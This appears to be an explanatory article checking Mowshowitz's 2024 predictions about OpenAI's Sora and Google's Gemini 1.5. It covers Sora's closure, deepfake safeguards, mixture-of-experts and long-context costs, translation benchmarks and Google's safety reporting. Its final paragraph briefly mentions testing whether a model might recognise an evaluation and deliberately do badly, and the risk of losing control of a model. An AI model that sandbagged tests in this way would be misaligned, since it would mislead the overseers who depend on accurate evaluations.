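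The forecast had proved wrong by the end of 2025, at least taken literally. On 30 September OpenAI launched Sora 2, which added dialogue and sound effects, along with an invitation-only app for sharing clips. The clips were 10 seconds long, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). The app soon had about a million daily users, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Late that year Disney agreed to license its characters to OpenAI and planned to show Sora videos on Disney+.

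But the number of daily users soon fell by more than half. Much of the app's appeal had been social. Users could put themselves and their friends into scenes, which OpenAI's testers said was what made the app fun. Mowshowitz had anticipated some of this. He thought people valued knowing who had made a video and being able to talk about it with others, and he expected most AI video to start from particular images, "real and otherwise", rather than from text alone. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked what Sora's main commercial uses would be, the answers included cheap, quick clips in the style of TikTok, which is close to what the app offered.

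Some of his readers were much more optimistic. One predicted that within two years a team of five to ten people would make the equivalent of a $500 million Marvel film in six months, for under $1 million. Two years later, the best version of Sora could produce clips up to 25 seconds long.

### Text ahead of video

Mowshowitz also ranked the uses of AI. He expected text to remain dominant, followed by text combined with other media such as audio, then images, and "only then video". OpenAI's decisions support his prediction. On 24 March 2026 the company announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of compute while all the leading AI companies were short of it, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on products for businesses. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*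 gave 24 September as the closing date for the service that let other companies build on the model.

He had warned that cost would matter even at 50 cents a minute, since users would often need several attempts to get what they wanted. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day. With fewer than half a million daily users, that is more than $2 per user per day. A chip shortage, which Altman had wanted to prevent with his $7 trillion plan, helped to end Sora two years later. OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's computing power to a new model for coding and business products even before it announced the closure.

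The closure is weaker evidence about AI video in general, because competitors kept going. Sora 2 Pro, the most advanced version, ranked 19th on one leaderboard around the time of the announcement, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. OpenAI was giving up a product that was expensive and no longer the best. The closure also ended the partnership with Disney, which was to invest up to $1 billion in OpenAI.

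OpenAI continued the research by moving the Sora team to simulating the world for robotics, the use Mowshowitz's reader had suggested. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the video model might also return. According to a Chinese account of that report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), OpenAI was negotiating with a startup that Peebles had founded with Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and investor Sujay Jaswa. The startup would adapt Sora for filmmakers, and OpenAI would receive shares. They hadn't settled whether the startup would get the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A tool for professionals who know what they want is closer to the use Mowshowitz thought plausible than an app full of clips made from short prompts.

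### Fakes and people's likenesses

His forecast about detecting fakes has held up less well. After a user showed a Sora video to Gemini 1.5 and it pointed out several inconsistencies, Mowshowitz concluded that AI detectors "should be very good for some time". Motamed and colleagues later ran a similar check, giving Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of clips, one real and one generated, and asking it to pick out the fake. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and at least 74.8% of the time for every other video model tested. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and a detector built for the job might do better.

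When OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024, it promised to build a detector for Sora's videos and to let specialists in misinformation, hateful content and bias try to misuse the model before release. Filters would reject prompts that asked for sexual content, extreme violence or a celebrity's likeness, and would check every frame of the finished video. When OpenAI released Sora that December, it blocked sexual deepfakes and let only a small group of testers upload pictures of people. It also added visible watermarks by default and C2PA metadata, which records in the file where the video came from. These help to identify a video from Sora, but a video without them could still come from another company's model.

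OpenAI made likenesses the main attraction of Sora 2. Users of the "cameo" feature, later renamed "characters", recorded a short video with sound to prove who they were. They could then choose who could use their likeness, see every video that included it, even other people's drafts, and withdraw permission at any time. These controls couldn't help a stranger who saw a clip elsewhere judge whether it was real.

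AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) said the app raised alarms "in Hollywood and elsewhere", and deepfakes were a central concern. A critic quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* said Sora had made it normal for people to be unsure what they were seeing, whether comedy or war footage from Iran, and expected the effects to outlast the app. The Decoder reported that OpenAI would permanently delete users' data once the deadlines for saving it had passed. The deletion doesn't remove copies people have already posted on other sites.

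## What did Gemini 1.5's million-token context window change?

Gemini 1.0, Google's previous generation of models, had a context window of 32,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model of the new generation, had a standard window of 128,000 tokens. Google also let a limited group of developers and businesses try one million tokens, and tested up to ten million in its own research. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI division, Google DeepMind, wrote in *Our next-generation model* that a million tokens is enough for an hour of video, 11 hours of audio or more than 700,000 words.

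Google also said that 1.5 Pro, a mid-sized model, performed about as well as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model, while using less compute. Google had begun selling access to Ultra only a week earlier. Mowshowitz called the timing "truly bizarre" in "The One and a Half Gemini".

### How a mixture of experts saves compute

Google credited part of the saving to a design called a mixture of experts. After attention, each layer of an ordinary transformer passes every token through the same large network. A mixture of experts replaces that network with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

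In a typical design, the router multiplies x, the list of numbers that represents the token, by a table of learned weights. This gives a score for every expert. The router keeps the highest scores, often just two, and turns them into shares gᵢ that add up to one. Only the chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs Eᵢ(x) in proportion to their shares:

y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

If there are 16 experts of equal size and the router picks two, this part of the layer does an eighth of the work it would do with all 16 running. The design doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. Developers also have to stop the router from sending nearly every token to the same few experts, usually by adding a training penalty for uneven use.

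Google (2024) told developers that the model "routes your request" to a group of expert networks. In the earlier Google designs that the announcement lists, such as the Switch Transformer, the router chooses experts for each token in every layer that has them, rather than once for the whole request. Google didn't say how many experts Gemini 1.5 had. Mowshowitz thought GPT-4 was probably also a mixture of experts, in which case the design gave Google no advantage over it.

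### The cost of a million tokens

A mixture of experts doesn't reduce the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the square of the input's length. Under full attention, going from 128,000 tokens to one million multiplies the comparisons by (1,000,000 ÷ 128,000)², or about 61. Ten million tokens would take a hundred times as many comparisons as one million.

Memory is also a problem, because a model normally stores the keys and values of every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. For example, a model with 50 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer would need about 205 kilobytes per token, or 205 gigabytes for a million tokens. Developers would have to spread that data over several chips.

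Google attributed the longer window only to "a series of machine learning innovations". It didn't disclose whether Gemini 1.5 compared every pair of tokens or skipped some, so the factor of 61 assumes full attention and isn't a measurement of Google's model. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at DeepMind, said it would have been hard to run the model at a decent speed without TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and the connections between them.

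An hour of video nearly fills Gemini 1.5's million-token window. The model took one frame from each second of video and treated it as a still image of 258 tokens, so it missed anything that happened between frames. An hour has 3,600 seconds, which comes to 3,600 × 258 = 928,800 tokens. According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a later generation raised the limit to three hours. At the old rate, that would take 2.8 million tokens. To fit three hours into about one million, a model has to use fewer than 100 tokens per frame or look at fewer frames.

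### Finding facts in a long text

In Google's basic test, called the "needle in a haystack", testers hid a short statement in a long text and asked the model to find it. Gemini 1.5 Pro found it 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens.

In a harder version of the test, the model had to find 100 different facts hidden in the text. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on short texts and stayed "relatively steady" up to a million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo got worse more quickly as the texts got longer and couldn't handle more than 128,000 tokens.

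Both tests specify what the model should look for. A hidden fact usually has little to do with the text around it, and the model can copy it without understanding the rest. Someone who asks whether a contract contradicts itself, or how a company's explanation changed over ten annual reports, can't point to the relevant sentences in advance. The model has to identify which passages matter and combine them, and missing one can change the answer.

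### Learning Kalamang from a book

Google's most striking experiment seemed to require this kind of understanding. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no online presence. Google put a grammar book and a simple word list into the prompt and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate. Its translations were almost random without these materials, but with them it scored 58.3 from English into Kalamang on the ChrF scale. The best earlier model had scored 45.8, and a person who learned from the same materials had scored 57.0.

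ChrF runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a correct one. It combines precision P, the share of the translation's strings that also occur in the correct version, with recall R, the share of the correct version's strings that occur in the translation. The usual formula gives recall more weight:

ChrF = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

A precision of 60% and a recall of 55% give a score of 55.9. A nearly correct word earns partial credit, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of the sentences were right.

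Gemini's lead of 1.3 points over the person is too small to mean much. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) notes that the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the person may have learned from them. For its human ratings, Google had the same person, a learner who wasn't fluent, judge both the model's translations and their own.

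Aycock and colleagues then investigated which parts of the book the model had learned from. They separated the book's translated example sentences from its grammar explanations and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model with the same million-token window. They scored the results with ChrF++, a version of ChrF that also accounts for word order.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
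|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Grammar explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs as printed in the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word analysis | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

With the whole book, Gemini scored 0.7 points higher translating into Kalamang and 0.3 points lower translating into English than it did with the better set of examples for each direction. A small translation model that the researchers trained on the examples came within 0.2 points of Gemini's score with the whole book for translation into Kalamang.

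Gemini learned from its prompt, since its scores doubled or tripled. But it learned mostly by imitating translated sentences, and there is little sign that it could apply a grammar rule it had read about. The examples make up less than a fifth of the book and would have fit in the standard window of 128,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro might have used the explanations better than Flash did, but Aycock and colleagues didn't test it because it was too expensive.

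### Later tests of reasoning over long texts

Newer tests measure retrieval and reasoning separately, and models score much higher on retrieval. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), most models did very well on basic retrieval, where the average score was above 80. The average fell to 57.7 for combining information from across a text, below 55 for summaries and for answering questions from details in the document, and below 49 for tracking whether a long text stayed consistent. Models trained to reason did much better than the others on logic, where the average was around 60.

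Performance depends on a task's difficulty as well as its length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on artificial tasks of 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the context window in Google's 2024 preview. Several did quite well on the easier versions, but performance "uniformly crashes" as the tasks get harder.

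A large window may not be the best way to handle a long document. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) used OOLONG-synth, a 2025 test in which models answer questions about the totals from many small classification tasks joined into one document. It compared GPT-5.4, which received each document whole, with a system built on a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that the researchers had trained to divide the document among several agents. The smaller model's system did worse on short documents but matched GPT-5.4 on those above 40,000 tokens, at a lower cost. On RULER, an older long-context test, the best models already score too close to the maximum to show much difference.

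*CorpusQA* (2026) tests models on up to ten million tokens, the length Google tried in 2024. Its questions require a model to gather evidence from across a collection of documents and calculate with it. The paper suggests that this will take new ways of combining information, not just a longer context window.

### Mowshowitz's assessment and the models of 2026

Mowshowitz had used Gemini 1.5 for less than a week and said he hadn't asked it enough questions to be confident. He thought recall was its main strength. Earlier models got worse at finding things as their windows filled up, so it was better to stay far below the limit. With Gemini 1.5, he wrote, "You really can use at least a lot of the million tokens."

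Other people's trials supported him. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, put two anachronisms into *The Great Gatsby* and asked several models to find them. GPT-4 failed, and Claude found both but also made things up. Gemini found both and also flagged the "Swastika Holding Company", which is in the original novel. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that this wasn't an anachronism, because the swastika was a fashionable symbol in the 1920s. Mowshowitz also warned that he had seen one very favourable report only because Hassabis had shared it.

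He was less impressed by a summary of a long video. Gemini produced it within a minute but left out important points and got the final outcome wrong. Most other summaries he saw were much better, so he considered this one unusually bad. The results of *LongBench Pro* suggest that two years later, summarising was still much harder for models than retrieval.

Google's context window has hardly grown since the 2024 preview of Gemini 1.5. Google released its current flagship, Gemini 4, to the public on 13 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists its window as 1.05 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached a million, so competitors have caught up with Google on length. The main change is that a window of this size is now an ordinary part of a product. Gemini 4 can also write up to a million tokens in one answer.

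Mowshowitz said that a million tokens "is not cheap inference, even for Google". Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists a million tokens of input to Argon at $4 from 1 December 2026, after an introductory price of $2. If a customer asks another question about the same material, Google can reuse its stored work and charges 20 cents to read it again. Output costs $20 per million tokens. A lawyer with one large case file can afford this, but the cost adds up for a company that sends thousands of long prompts a day.

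He also expected developers to get GPT-4's quality for about the price of GPT-3.5, the weaker model behind most AI products at the time. Google has kept selling cheaper models alongside its best one. The cheapest version of Gemini 4, Hydrogen, costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens.

His boldest expectation was that Google would soon have an advantage over OpenAI, "at least until GPT-5 shows up", and a clearly better free product. He based this on the new model's efficiency, Google's chips, and the company's ability to put Gemini into services such as Gmail. Google has stayed near the front, but the long window didn't give it a lasting lead. In 2026, *PredicateLongBench* drew its selection of leading closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

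### Google's safety reports

Mowshowitz complained that the safety section of Google's technical report contained little beyond a statement that the company had followed its procedure. The section didn't describe the method further, and the scores were similar to those of Gemini 1.0 Pro. Pichai and Hassabis had mentioned "extensive evaluations" of content safety and harmful stereotypes, and said Google was still developing tests for the risks of long inputs.

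In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out procedures for detecting when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and for preparing countermeasures. That month, at a summit in Seoul, Google also promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. It had made similar promises to the White House and under a G7 code of conduct in 2023.

Google nevertheless released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank,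 called it "meager" and described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency".

The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Google called the model a preview and said a fuller report would come with the final version, but anyone could already use it. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public has access, and to name the outside organisations that test each model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5.

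Google had published a longer report by then, in late June. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared companies' tests for chemical and biological dangers, and rated the detail as moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

Google has since published more information about its models, and sooner. Google DeepMind promised in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) to give more information than earlier cards had. Its separate report on that model's most serious risks described estimates of the harm the model might help someone cause as "highly uncertain". Its *Model cards* index dates the card for Gemini 4 Argon to the day of the model's release.

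Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It has sections on independent testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and on the danger of people losing control of the model. It also covers the methods Mowshowitz found missing in 2024, including how testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities and whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly.
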